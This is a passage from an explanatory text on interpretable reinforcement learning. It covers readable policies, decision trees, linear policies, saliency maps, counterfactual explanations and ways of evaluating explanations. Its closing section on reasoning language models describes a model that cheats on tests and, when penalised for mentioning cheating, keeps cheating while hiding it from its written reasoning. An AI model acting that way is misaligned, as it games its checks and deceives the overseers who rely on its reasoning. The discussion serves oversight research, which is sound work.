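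Some programs are readable, but their output is hard to predict. The code of Weng's Ant planner shows how the robot chooses a movement, but a reader would have to run dozens of physics simulations to find out which movement it will choose. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill's programs for the grid worlds also plan at every step, by calculating the value of each square from its neighbours. Such a policy can be decomposable in Lipton's terms, since every part has a meaning, without being simulatable.

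Other programs contain a fitted model. Zhang and colleagues' agent used a small set of recorded HalfCheetah runs, totalling 10,000 steps, to write a policy based on *kernel ridge regression*, which predicts an action from the current state's similarity to recorded states. Anyone can open the Python file, but the policy's behaviour depends on a long list of fitted numbers, as a network's does.

There is little evidence about how well people understand these programs. Hu and colleagues showed theirs to 20 graduate students with computer science backgrounds, who said they could understand the code and found the comments helpful. The study didn't test whether the students could predict what the programs would do. Chirra and colleagues disclose that they used GPT-6 Astra to help interpret the policies their coding agents had written. They may have done so only to save time, but this suggests even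 specialists don't find such programs quick to read.

Having a language model explain the code is still safer than having it explain a network's decisions, because a person can check each statement against the lines it refers to. Comments can also be wrong, but a person can check them in the same way against the code, which determines the action regardless of the comment.

For this reason, the policy can be transparent even though the language model that wrote it is opaque. GPT-6 Astra is a far larger network than any lander policy, and nobody can read from its weights why it used a threshold of 2.8. But once the program is finished, the network plays no part in the program's decisions.

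Some methods use programs written by language models to train a neural network, so the final policy is again stored in weights. In the card game Hanabi, where players must infer a lot from a long history of hints, Chirra and colleagues' programs scored at most 21.9 out of 25 when playing with copies of themselves, while the best networks scored 24.5. Chirra and colleagues then trained networks with a penalty for departing from a program's choices. These networks scored 24.3 and cooperated better with bots that play like people.

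The search for a program also leaves a record that PPO's training doesn't. Chirra and colleagues required their coding agents to log the hypothesis behind each revision, its results and why they kept or rejected it. A developer can see from the log which ideas failed. The log doesn't make the procedure algorithmically transparent, because separate runs still produce different programs that nobody can predict, and the stated reasons are the language model's own account of its choices.

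## What readability costs in performance and generality

Making a reinforcement learning method readable can lower its score on a single task or narrow the range of tasks it can handle. A decision tree that keeps CartPole's pole up as well as a network does has lost no performance by being readable, but the method that produced it may not work for Atari games or robots. Heuillet and colleagues claimed in 2020 that nearly all of the loss was in the range of tasks.

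### Forty thousand copies

Kohler and colleagues measured how much score is lost when simpler policies replace trained networks on 16 tasks: eight simple control tasks, four simulated robots and four Atari games. They copied the networks into about 40,000 simpler policies, roughly 35,000 for the simple control tasks and only 400 for the Atari games. The copies belong to 15 classes: linear formulas, five sizes of decision tree, five sizes of oblique tree, and four sizes of small network with 2 to 16 units in each hidden layer.

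They measured readability without human readers. *Inference time*, the time a computer takes to choose one action, stands in for the effort of working out a decision by hand. *Policy size*, in bytes, stands in for the effort of reading the whole policy. Before measuring, they *unfolded* every policy into plain Python that writes out each multiplication and comparison. Without this step, small and large policies of the same class scored almost the same, because library functions hid the difference.

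Inference time and size in bytes can rank policies differently. Trees are faster than networks because each decision follows a single path, but a network can take up fewer bytes than a tree with a similar number of parameters. Both measures also concern only simulatability, so a tree that tests meaningless features, like the trees Qian and Zhao fitted for MsPacman, would score the same as a tree of the same shape that tests height and speed.

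Kohler and colleagues then ran the best-scoring policy of each class for 100 new episodes. By either measure, a small network best combined score and readability on LunarLander, and a tree did on Pong. Simplifying the lander policy did not lower its score until the policy became very simple. In Pong, only the more readable copies reached the score that counts as solving the game, and they conclude that the game requires a minimum level of readability. This can't be literally true, because the DQN network they copied also reaches that score. More likely, the less readable copies were harder to fit in only five runs of each copying method.

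None of the copies solved Seaquest. The small networks failed along with the trees and formulas, so their failure is weak evidence against readable policies in particular. All the copies may have been too small for the game.

Kohler and colleagues fitted a model that predicts inference time and size from seven facts about each task, to find out what makes a task hard for readable policies. The number of inputs mattered most, accounting for 81% of the total importance for inference time and 36% for size. This is partly because each extra input adds one coefficient per action to a linear policy. The three tasks with the most inputs are all Atari games, so the model can't easily separate the number of inputs from whatever else makes those games hard.

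On the simple control tasks, the copies almost always matched the original networks. On the robot tasks and Atari games, they scored lower on average, even with the best copying method. Some of these copies still count as solutions because of where the thresholds are set. Kohler and colleagues lowered several robot thresholds that they found too strict, and HalfCheetah counts as solved at 3,000 points, although networks can score over 11,000 on a similar version of the task.

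### Linear policies for simulated robots

Copying another policy may not find the best policy in a class. In *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) trained linear policies directly on six simulated robots. These policies set each joint's force to a weighted sum of the inputs. In most of the experiments, the researchers first rescaled each input by its average and spread, which also makes the coefficients easier to compare than those of the MountainCar policy.

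Training starts with a table of coefficients, $M$, that are all zero. In each round, the program generates random changes $\delta_k$ to the whole table. It runs the robot once with a small multiple of each change added and once with it subtracted, and gets the returns $r_k^+$ and $r_k^-$. It then updates the table:

$$M \leftarrow M + \frac{\alpha}{b\,\sigma_R}\sum_{k=1}^{b}\left(r_k^+ - r_k^-\right)\delta_k$$

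The sum covers the $b$ changes with the best results, $\sigma_R$ is the spread of their returns, and $\alpha$ sets the step size. If adding a change worked better than subtracting it, the coefficients move in the direction of that change. The method has no critic and no bootstrapping, so it uses neither the network nor the value estimates.

The table compares the highest average scores with those of PPO and SAC (soft actor-critic), an algorithm that also rewards a policy for staying random. Mania and colleagues read the network scores off published graphs, so these scores are approximate.

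| Robot | Training steps | Linear policy | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 1 million | 361 | 110 (PPO) |
| Hopper | 1 million | 3,047 | 2,300 (PPO) |
| HalfCheetah | 1 million | 2,345 | 1,900 (PPO) |
| Walker2d | 1 million | 894 | 3,500 (PPO) |
| Hopper | 2 million | 3,306 | 3,000 (SAC) |
| Walker2d | 5 million | 4,205 | 3,500 (SAC) |
| HalfCheetah | 10 million | 5,024 | 11,500 (SAC) |
| Ant | 10 million | 2,072 | 2,500 (SAC) |

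On Humanoid, linear policies averaged over 11,500 points, the highest reported at the time. How linear policies compare with deep RL can depend heavily on the length of training. On HalfCheetah, the linear policy was ahead of PPO after a million steps, but after ten million it had less than half of SAC's score.

Mania and colleagues chose the settings for these results separately for each robot. During training, they also removed the bonus for staying upright, because with it the robots learned to stand still for a thousand steps. When they repeated the training with 100 random seeds, it succeeded about 70% of the time on five of the robots but only 20% of the time on Walker2d.

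"Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning" trains linear policies as a simple baseline for RL research, and making them readable was not a goal. The HalfCheetah policy has 17 inputs and 6 forces, so it has 102 coefficients. A Humanoid policy has 376 inputs and 17 forces, so it has 6,392. Each coefficient has a clear meaning because it gives how much one input changes one force, but the robot's movement depends on how those forces act on its body over hundreds of steps. Some of the trained Humanoids hopped on one leg, walked backwards or moved in a swirl. A reader would have trouble telling these gaits apart from the coefficients without running the simulation.

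### An optimal tree for every maze

Experiments can't rule out that a class contains a better policy than the ones already found. But Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin (2022), in *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes*, proved that every maze of a certain kind has an optimal policy that is a shallow decision tree.

Mansour and colleagues consider a flat maze whose obstacles are rectangles aligned with the axes. The agent moves one step at a time, up, down, left or right, and tries to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. The researchers extend every obstacle's edges into lines across the whole maze, add a vertical and a horizontal line through the goal, and call the points where the lines cross *corners*. The lines divide the free space into rectangles. Within each rectangle, the agent can make its horizontal and vertical moves in any order without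 hitting an obstacle or lengthening the route. The researchers use this freedom to prove that some shortest route always runs from corner to corner.

A standard shortest-path algorithm can then calculate the distance $V(c)$ from each corner $c$ to the goal. From any position $s$, the agent should head for the corner of its own rectangle that minimises

$$d(s,c) + V(c)$$

where $d(s,c)$ is the number of steps to that corner. If one corner is 3 steps away and 10 from the goal, and another is 1 step away and 14 from the goal, the agent should go to the first, because 13 is less than 15.

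The tree finds the agent's rectangle by repeatedly halving the range of possible positions, then compares the corners. With $k$ obstacles in $d$ dimensions, its depth is at most proportional to

$$\log k + 2^d$$

The logarithm comes from the halving and the $2^d$ from the number of corners a box can have.

The proof assumes that the map is known, so it applies to planning, not to learning by trial and error. It also assumes that every obstacle is a box and that the agent's moves are predictable, except that a move may fail with some fixed probability and leave the agent in place. The tree compares corners using weighted sums of the inputs, which makes it an oblique tree and harder to read than an ordinary one. In ten dimensions, a box has 1,024 corners to compare.

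The bound also limits only the tree's depth, not its total number of nodes. A flat maze with 100 obstacles can have 201 lines in each direction and therefore about 40,000 rectangles. A person needs only about 19 tests to find the next move, but the whole tree can have tens of thousands of branches. By Kohler and colleagues' measures, the tree would do well on inference time and badly on policy size. They object that Mansour and colleagues treat the policy as interpretable simply because it is a tree. The tree's numbers are also less informative than they look, since $V(c)$ gives the length of the remaining route but not the route itself.

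The theorem proves that an optimal policy can be easy to simulate one move at a time, but not that a person can understand the policy as a whole. Mansour and colleagues write that readable policies for Go, chess or Atari may exist even though no one has found them. Language models have since written strong programs for several Atari games.

### Whether the trade-off is a myth

Cynthia Rudin, one of the three people behind the maze theorem, had already called it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily trade off in machine learning, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). When the inputs are meaningful, simple and complex methods often perform about equally well after the data is prepared. Understanding a model also helps people find mistakes in the data, and correcting those can matter more than the choice of algorithm.

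Rudin's example is a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid from inspection reports, repair tickets and cable records going back to the 1890s. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Interpreting the results and reprocessing the data led to much larger gains, and the most accurate final models were simple.

Another example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. It can draw on more than 130 factors, yet three if-then rules about age, sex and past offences were about as accurate on data from one Florida county. This is a good reason not to buy COMPAS, but it is weak evidence about neural networks. Rudin notes that experts designed COMPAS by hand and that it would probably be interpretable if its owner published the formula.

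Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, add a theoretical reason to expect simple models to do well. They define the *Rashomon set* as all the models whose error is close to that of a reference model $f^*$, such as the best one:

$$\{f : \mathrm{Loss}(f) \le \mathrm{Loss}(f^*) + \epsilon\}$$

If this set is large and simple models can closely approximate complicated ones, the set probably contains a simple model. In practice, similar performance from many different algorithms suggests that the set is large.

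The argument is weaker for RL. In supervised learning, a model that closely approximates an accurate model is usually accurate too. But a policy that agrees with a good policy in nearly every state can still earn far less reward, because one mistake changes which states come next, as when the agent in the corridor walks past the passage. The practical hint also fails on the lander, where PPO networks score far higher than small trees trained with PPO.

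Rudin's claim about structured data depends on meaningful inputs, so it applies best to tasks like bridge maintenance or landing a craft from eight named measurements. Rudin and colleagues accept that neural networks have an advantage on images and other raw data. For such data they recommend networks with a more understandable structure, which is a weaker standard than a fully readable model. They also write that there is "almost always" a trade-off between accuracy and *sparsity* (how few parts a model uses), especially for very small models. Most studies of readable policies measure something close to sparsity, because they count nodes, coefficients or bytes. They can therefore find a real trade-off without contradicting Rudin.

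Rudin's point about finding mistakes does apply to RL. Reading the Pong tree showed that the agent was following its opponent's paddle, and reading the bridge policy led to a cheaper rule that PPO had missed. Comparing policies by their scores after a single training run leaves out these gains.

Rudin suggests banning opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. A milder proposal would require organisations that introduce an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same problem. In RL, that would mean publishing the scores of a linear policy and a decision tree alongside the network's. Mania and colleagues similarly recommend testing simple baselines before more complex methods.

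### The three examples from 2020

Heuillet and colleagues cite three works for their claim about performance, and two of them use neural networks as policies.

One is the extension of DDPG, which the survey doesn't count as transparent. *Shapley Q-value* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) trained teams of agents on three cooperative tasks. The performance half of the claim holds up reasonably well. In the hardest version of a traffic task, its cars avoided collisions in 87.0% of episodes, against 85.3% for the best competing method. In the easiest version, it was slightly behind the best competitor, at 93.3% against 93.7%.

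In a task where three predators chase prey, Wang and colleagues checked whether predators closer to the prey got more credit for the team's reward. The correlation between credit and closeness was 0.32, higher than for the other methods but still weak. The critics that compute this credit are themselves neural networks, and the agents don't use the critics when they choose actions.

The second work, *Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zambaldi, Raposo and colleagues, 2018), uses a network that divides an image into small regions and applies *attention* to them. Attention is a calculation that gives each region a set of weights for how much information to take from every other region. In a puzzle with coloured keys and locked boxes, one group of weights linked each key to the locks it could open. This suggests that the network had learned which objects belong together, but the weights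 don't show how it turns that information into a move. Rudin and colleagues classify this work as post-hoc explanation.

Attention clearly improved performance in the puzzle, where agents with it solved over 98% of levels and agents without it solved under 75%. The *StarCraft II* results are a different story:

| Mini-game | Best earlier agent | New network without attention | New network with attention |
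|---|---|---|---|
| Move to a beacon | 26 | 27 | 27 |
| Collect mineral shards | 104 | 187 | 196 |
| Find and defeat zerglings | 50 | 61 | 62 |
| Defeat roaches | 132 | 295 | 303 |
| Defeat zerglings and banelings | 125 | 602 | 736 |
| Collect minerals and gas | 3,351 | 5,055 | 4,906 |
| Build marines | 6 | 120 | 123 |

Most of the improvement over earlier agents came without attention, the only part of the network that offers any explanation. The record scores therefore don't show that a transparent method performs well.

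The remaining work, *Towards Symbolic Reinforcement Learning with Common Sense* (2018), fits the survey's definition better. As Heuillet and colleagues describe it, the method splits the state into smaller states, one for each object, and gives nearby objects more importance. It was tested on a single game about retrieving objects, which is too little evidence to support a claim about what transparent methods achieve most of the time.

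There is better evidence for a narrower version of the claim. Linear policies competed with the best neural networks of 2018 on several robots, and decision trees trained with PPO match networks on simple control tasks. The survey also contrasts RL with ordinary machine learning, but seems to get the contrast backwards. When the inputs are meaningful, there is often a simple supervised model that is about as accurate as complex ones, while in RL small trees fail on the lander even though all eight of its inputs are meaningful.

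### What counts as general-purpose

The survey also claims that most transparent methods target one specific task. Whether that is true depends on what counts as general, and people use the word in at least three ways. They may mean that the same algorithm, the same trained policy, or the same input format works on many tasks.

| Method | Same algorithm | Same policy | Same input format |
|---|---|---|---|
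| DQN on Atari | yes, with one configuration | no | yes, screen pixels |
| Random search for linear policies | yes, but with settings for each robot | no | no, each robot has its own list of measurements |
| Copying networks into trees | yes | no | no, each task needs its own named inputs |
| Programs written by language models | yes | rarely | partly, since the model can write code to read the input |

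DQN is known for using the same algorithm and input format across 49 Atari games in 2015, although each game needed its own network. DreamerV3, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, is general in a similar way. One configuration handled more than 150 tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots and Minecraft, but the agent had to train from scratch for each one. DreamerV3 learns a *world model*, a network that predicts what will follow from each action, and trains its policy on experience simulated by that model. The world model is another network that nobody can read.

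A policy can also generalize more modestly, to new versions of its own task. Zambaldi and colleagues trained their agents on puzzles that required opening up to four boxes. On puzzles that required six, eight or ten, the agents with attention solved over 88%, while the agents without it solved at most 5%. A maze tree cannot adapt in this way because it contains the positions of the obstacles and the goal. If someone moves the goal, the tree is wrong, although the algorithm can build a new one.

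Transparent methods no longer lack a reusable algorithm. Kohler and colleagues used the same copying procedures for many different tasks, and SYMPOL trains trees with PPO itself, so anyone who can run PPO on a task with named inputs can train a tree there. Saulières's survey of papers up to 2024 lists ten that learn a policy directly as a decision tree. Unlike DQN, these methods still need named inputs, and this requirement is the main limit on where readable policies can be used. Kohler and colleagues' object list for Breakout has 452 numbers, and someone had to write software to extract such a list for each game.

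Language models lessen this drawback because they can also write the extraction code, as Codex did in Weng's Atari runs. Saulières lists only three works that learn a program directly, so this change is recent. The weak results on robots that need exact forces show that the procedure cannot yet do everything PPO can.

Programs can also be more general policies than trees. The maze algorithm, which draws the lines, calculates the distances and heads for the best corner, would make a short program that works in every maze of this kind. People can read and check that program far more easily than a tree with tens of thousands of branches. But to predict which way the agent will go in a particular maze, they would have to do the shortest-path calculation, whose results the tree already stores in its numbers.

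## Explaining an opaque agent from its behaviour

Readable policies need inputs that people can name, and even then they score below networks on some tasks. Developers who keep the network can treat it as a black box. They feed it states, record its actions and look for patterns, without interpreting its weights.

### Blurring the screen one patch at a time

A *saliency map* is a copy of the agent's input that is brightest where the input most affects the network's output. The importance maps that failed to reveal the Pong agents' reliance on the opponent's paddle were saliency maps. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) devised a way to draw these maps for agents that play from pixels. They trained their agents with A3C, so each has an actor and a critic, and gave each one a memory of earlier frames.

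The program first picks a point in the current frame $I$ and blurs the area around it:

$$I' = I \odot (1 - M) + B \odot M$$

Here $B$ is a blurred copy of the whole frame, $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel, and $M$ is a mask that is close to 1 at the chosen point and fades towards 0 a few pixels away. The result is sharp everywhere except near that point. If the ball is there, its position becomes uncertain. Earlier methods covered the area with a grey square, but this adds new edges that the network may react to.

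The program then runs the network on both frames and compares the raw scores $z_a$ that it gives the actions before turning them into probabilities:

$$S = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_a \left(z_a - z'_a\right)^2$$

Suppose the scores for moving up, staying and moving down are 2, 1 and 0, and that blurring the ball changes them to 1, 1 and 1. The ball's saliency is then ½ × (1 + 0 + 1) = 1. If blurring a corner of the screen changes nothing, the corner's saliency is 0. The program repeats this at every fifth pixel in each direction, which takes 256 runs for a frame of 80 by 80 pixels. It then enlarges the grid of results to fit the screen and adds it to the picture in blue. A second map, in red, shows how much each blur changes the critic's value for the state.

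If blurring a patch adds the same amount to every raw score, the policy's action probabilities don't change, but $S$ is positive and the map can still highlight the patch. Greydanus and colleagues used raw scores because these gave sharper maps.

The agent's memory also makes the map harder to interpret, because the blur affects only the current frame. In Pong, the map highlighted the agent's own paddle but barely highlighted the approaching ball. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that beats this particular opponent. That may be right, but the agent could also have remembered the ball's path from earlier frames, so the map doesn't show that the ball's position is irrelevant.

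The researchers had better evidence from agents in which they had planted a fault. They added a row of "hint pixels" to the top of the screen that revealed the move an expert agent would make, and trained agents to copy the expert. Control agents saw random hints, so they had to learn from the game itself. Nobody could tell the two kinds apart by watching them play, but the saliency maps highlighted the hint pixels only for the agents that relied on them.

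Greydanus and colleagues also showed 31 students videos of one agent of each kind. After watching the plain videos, 35.5% thought the control agent had the more robust strategy, and this rose to 58.1% after they watched videos with maps. The students always saw the plain videos first, so some of the gain may come from watching the agents a second time.

Maps also helped explain why several agents played MsPacman badly. The agents weren't tracking the ghosts, so the researchers checked the rewards and found that an agent lost no points when a ghost caught it.

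### Testing the maps by altering the game

In MsPacman, the map suggested where to look and a separate check found the likely cause. Researchers often skip the second step. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) reviewed 90 papers that cited saliency methods and found 46 claims about agents, in 11 of the papers, that used maps as evidence. All 46 treated the bright areas as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 went on to explain its behaviour. Only three came with further experimental evidence. Some could hardly be tested, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

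Atrey and colleagues turned such claims into predictions. If a saliency map lights up because the agent has learned a concept, it should light up in the same way wherever that concept appears. To test this, they used a version of the Atari games that lets researchers move objects. Moving an object, unlike blurring a patch, gives a picture that the game could produce. They trained their agents with A2C and drew three types of saliency map.

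Their first test used Breakout, where strong agents knock a tunnel through the wall of bricks so that the ball bounces around behind it. The map is bright at the tunnel, which suggests that the agent aims there. But when the researchers shifted the whole wall sideways, the tunnel became brighter in some positions and dimmer in others. Moving the ball and paddle along with the wall didn't restore the original pattern of brightness. The brightness therefore depended on where the tunnel was, so the map can't simply be showing a general rule about tunnels that the agent has learned. The test compared maps but didn't measure whether the agent still hit the ball towards the moved tunnel.

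The second test did measure behaviour. In Amidar, a maze game, the score display was often as bright on the map as the player's character. The researchers froze the score, made it count down from 3,000, reset it to zero every few steps or replaced it with random numbers. The agent's play got worse to differing degrees, usually because it died earlier, yet the brightness of the score changed over time almost as it had before. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in brightness was at most 0.274. The map was useful in showing that the score, which a good player could ignore, mattered to the agent. But it did not show how the agent used the score or how badly it would play without it.

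The last test showed that enemies in Amidar did not light up as they came near, although people who watched the videos thought they did. Over 1,000 frames, the correlations between an enemy's distance and its brightness were weak and differed in sign from one enemy to another. When the researchers changed the enemies' positions, the correlations lay between −0.063 and 0.039.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are good for suggesting hypotheses but can't confirm them. Research on image classification gives another reason for caution. Some techniques produced the same map even after researchers had randomised the network's weights, as Olson, Khanna and colleagues note in a paper on a rival method.

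### Choosing which moments to show

A saliency map still leaves someone with thousands of frames to watch. *Behaviour summaries* cut the viewing down to a few clips. The best-known method, from Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, ranks states by how much the choice of action matters:

$$\text{importance}(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

For an agent that always takes the best action, this is the same quantity that VIPER uses to weight its training states.

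People who watched these summaries judged agents' abilities better than people who watched baseline summaries, and a version that avoids similar clips worked better still. However, the formula ranks a state highly if even one action is disastrous, including an action that no trained agent would take. *I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that if two agents both handle such states well, their summaries could look alike even if one agent is far better overall. The formula also needs Q-values, which PPO and A2C agents don't have, so a program has to rank their states another way, such as by how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the actions.

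Viewers of a summary also have to find the pattern for themselves. In *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) used a language model to find it. They recorded 50 episodes from each of several agents in small grid worlds, turned every observation and action into a sentence, and had GPT-4 Turbo summarise each agent's habits. According to one summary, an agent avoids moving obstacles but makes unnecessary turns when they are close together. People preferred these texts to the clips and were at least as good at telling agents apart with them. But the texts describe only what an agent does, and the method needs software that can put each observation into words.

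### Changing a state until the action changes

People often want to know why an agent didn't do something else. One way to explain this is to show them a *counterfactual state*, which is the real state changed just enough that the agent would choose differently. If removing one alien makes a Space Invaders agent stop shooting, that alien was probably the reason for the shot.

Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, trained a network to draw such pictures. One part compresses a frame into a code and is trained to leave out whatever would reveal the agent's action. Another part redraws the frame from this code and a set of action probabilities, so changing the probabilities changes only the parts of the picture related to the action. The method starts from the activity in the agent's last hidden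 layer, so it isn't entirely external.

A user study tested whether counterfactual pictures help people spot a flawed agent. Two Space Invaders agents scored about the same, but one of them couldn't see its own ship. Thirty people who weren't machine learning experts watched a video of each agent and said which one was flawed, and 57% were right. After they studied 20 examples with counterfactual pictures, 90% were right. The share who could also name the flaw rose from zero to 60%. In the flawed agent's pictures the ship never moved, because its position made no difference to that agent's choices.

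Another 30 people saw real frames instead. For each example, the program searched 25 million stored frames for the one that the agent represented most similarly to the original but in which it acted differently. This group's success rate fell from 63% to 47%, a drop that could be due to chance. Although the frames were real, they were confusing because they often differed from the original in many irrelevant ways.

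The jump from 57% to 90% is large, but the task was easier than real debugging. The participants knew one of the two agents was faulty and chose the flaw from a list of four. The researchers also used a different setting for the flawed agent's picture generator to make the changes more visible. A developer who has only one agent and doesn't know what is wrong with it would have none of this help.

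Generated pictures can also be wrong. Saulières reproduces one from this method that is meant to show when an agent playing Ms. Pac-Man would move left, but the Ms. Pac-Man character is missing. She is at least partly visible in a picture from a later method, *GANterfactual-RL* (2023).

If the state is a short list of named values, no drawing is needed. *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) changes one value at a time, working outwards from the original state until the action changes. It also records the whole region of connected states in which the action stays the same. For a trained taxi agent about to pick up a passenger, this region contained only three states, which differed only in the destination. Moving the taxi or the passenger by one step changed the action, as it should. For a decision to drive south, the region had 125 states. In another grid world, a PPO agent's decision to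 move forward held in only two states, so almost any small change would have made the agent turn.

These answers are exact because the program queries the agent itself about every state. But the search grows with the size of the region, and someone has to decide which values count as one step apart. The method also includes states that the agent may never be able to reach.

### Habits that no single action reveals

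Saliency maps and counterfactual states came to RL from image classification, where each output is separate, but an agent's actions affect what it sees next. When a Pong agent scores with a shot that its opponent can't reach, it may have started setting up that shot many frames earlier, and a saliency map of the final frame can't show that.

Often what needs explaining is a habit rather than a single event. In *BXRL*, Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) imagine a music service that performs well except that it answers 10% of requests with *The Final Countdown*. Playing that song once is fine, so explaining any single choice would miss the problem, while explaining the whole policy would bury it among everything else the service does. Pooling three surveys, they counted 105 papers that explain single actions, 192 that explain policies and 11 that explain episodes. They found no method that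 lets someone specify a habit and ask for its cause.

Their proposal is to define a habit as a number that one can calculate from the policy. For example, a developer may notice that the lander keeps firing its main engine after it has landed. The developer collects a fixed set $D$ of states in which both legs are on the ground and averages the probability of that action:

$$m(\pi) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{s \in D} \pi(\text{main engine} \mid s)$$

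If $m$ is 0.3, the agent fires the engine in 30% of such states on average. The developer can compare $m$ between agents or track it through training. Because $m$ changes smoothly with the network's weights, a program can also calculate which direction of change in the weights would increase it. Training steps that moved the weights in that direction strengthened the habit, and the experience used in those steps may have caused it.

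Rachum and colleagues describe how three existing methods could be adapted to explain habits in this way, but they haven't built any of the adaptations. With a fixed set of states, the measure is smooth and takes little compute, but it can stay high after the agent has stopped reaching those states, when the habit no longer matters in practice.

### Whether an explanation is any good

In their 2020 survey, Heuillet and colleagues wrote that the quality of an explanation is always subjective because it depends on the audience and the purpose. Many researchers therefore ask people how clear or satisfying they found an explanation. There are at least three other ways to test one.

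| Test | What researchers measure | How a poor explanation can pass |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | People's ratings of clarity, usefulness or trust | It sounds plausible but is false |
| Faithfulness | How closely the explanation matches the network | It is accurate but too complicated to use |
| Prediction | Whether people can foresee the agent's actions or name its goal | The answer is easy to guess from the task |
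| Repair | How well a faulty agent performs after someone has tried to fix it | The person would have found the fault anyway |

A printout of all 1.7 million weights in the Atari network would be perfectly faithful, but it wouldn't help anyone understand the agent's behaviour. A distilled decision tree can be easy to read and still be unfaithful, if it chooses different actions from the network in the states that matter.

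Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, object that ratings measure people's opinions of an explanation, not whether it works. They recommend testing what people can do with the explanation, such as predicting the agent's next action, naming its goal or saying which change to the state would alter its choice. Each task has a weakness. A next-action test is easy to set up, but a developer learns little from it about an agent that takes thousands of actions, and an explanation that mentions the next action gives away the answer. To test whether people can name the goal, researchers have to train several agents with different rewards.

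An early experiment of this kind had modest results. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) tested how well 124 people understood an agent in a simple strategy game. One group got no explanation, one got saliency maps, one got bars that split the agent's expected reward by type, and one got both the maps and the bars. Only the group that got both understood the agent significantly better than the group that got no explanation.

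In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained four DQN agents to play Ms. Pac-Man with different goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life as fast as possible. They showed 100 people moments from the game, each with an explanation of one agent's decision, and asked which goal that agent had. The researchers paired each moment with all four agents, so people couldn't identify the goal from the moment alone. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

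| Explanation | Correct answers | Rated understanding, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent at a similar moment in its training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Rewards the agent expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| The next action, in words | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

People felt they understood the sentence about the next action almost as well as the video, but they answered correctly about half as often with the sentence. Those who were very confident in an answer based on the sentence were right only 20.8% of the time. With the saliency maps, the most popular answer was wrong for all four goals. People did better than chance with the list of expected rewards, mostly because only the agent whose goal was to lose a life had negative expected rewards. For the other goals, their accuracy was close to chance.

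The explanation that worked best was also the simplest, a video of what the agent did next. Judging a saliency map by whether it reveals a long-term goal is a little unfair, since the map describes a single decision, but developers do draw conclusions about goals from these maps. Towers and colleagues note that two earlier studies with similar tasks also found high confidence alongside poor accuracy. They cite a review in which only 16 of 74 papers on explaining RL agents had tested their explanations on people.

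### Repair as the test

A developer mainly wants an explanation in order to fix something. EvalXRL, the benchmark of planted bugs that Rachum and colleagues proposed in August 2026, would therefore judge explanations by the repairs they lead to. A coding agent receives a faulty RL agent, its source code and one explanation method, which it can use as often as its budget allows. It can change the code and retrain the agent before it submits a repair. A separate program then measures the repaired agent's performance $P$ and calculates

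$$\text{score} = \frac{P_{\text{repaired}} - P_{\text{faulty}}}{P_{\text{healthy}} - P_{\text{faulty}}}$$

with results below 0 counted as 0 and results above 1 as 1. If the faulty agent earns 20 points, a healthy one 100 and the repaired one 80, the score is 0.75. The explanation method gets credit only for the improvement over a coding agent that had no explanation. If that one reached 60 points, for a score of 0.5, the method is worth 0.25. For comparison, another coding agent receives a plain description of the fault.

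Not all the planned faults are in the code. For example, a data centre's cooling system might have been trained on summer weather but have to work in winter, or its temperature sensor might read 5°C too high. Rachum and colleagues expect at least one method to make repairs worse by drawing attention to a real symptom that isn't the cause.

The August paper describes the design of EvalXRL but has no results yet, and it names a pilot run as the next step. The main uncertainty is whether an explanation that helps a language model would also help a person, who may get more from a picture than from a table of numbers. The coding agent's full access to the source code could also hide the value of some explanations. For example, anyone who reads the settings would notice a discount factor of 0.3, so an explanation method could add nothing for the coding agent and still be useful to someone who has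 only the trained agent.

### Agents that write out their reasoning

Developers also use PPO and related methods to train language models. The state is the text so far, each action adds the next word or part of a word, and the reward may depend on whether the final answer is correct. Many of these models write out their reasoning before they answer, so the agent's behaviour includes text that looks like an explanation of that behaviour.

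A model's written reasoning has an advantage over explanations that a separate program adds later. Everything the model writes becomes part of its input for the next step, so the reasoning can be part of how it reaches the answer. A reader may see a plan to cheat on a test before the model carries it out, without special tools. But the training objective doesn't require the text to be complete or true, and the model can do some of its reasoning inside the network without writing it down.

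Training can even make a model's written reasoning a less reliable guide to its behaviour. Suppose a model sometimes cheats on its tests, and its developers penalise it whenever its reasoning mentions cheating. The model can avoid the penalty by no longer cheating or by cheating without mentioning it. The mentions disappear either way, so someone who reads only the reasoning can't tell which the model has learned.

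A developer can test a model's written reasoning much as Atrey and colleagues tested saliency maps, by changing something and watching the result. For example, the developer can alter one step and let the model continue from there. If the answer changes, that step mattered, though the model may have left out other reasons. If the answer stays the same, the model may not have relied on that step, or it may have corrected the error without writing down the correction.

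## Looking inside the network

Researchers may still be able to understand a network that isn't transparent by using a second method. The methods in the last section mostly treat the network as a black box, but researchers can also record the outputs of its hidden units, change those outputs and see how this affects the agent's play.

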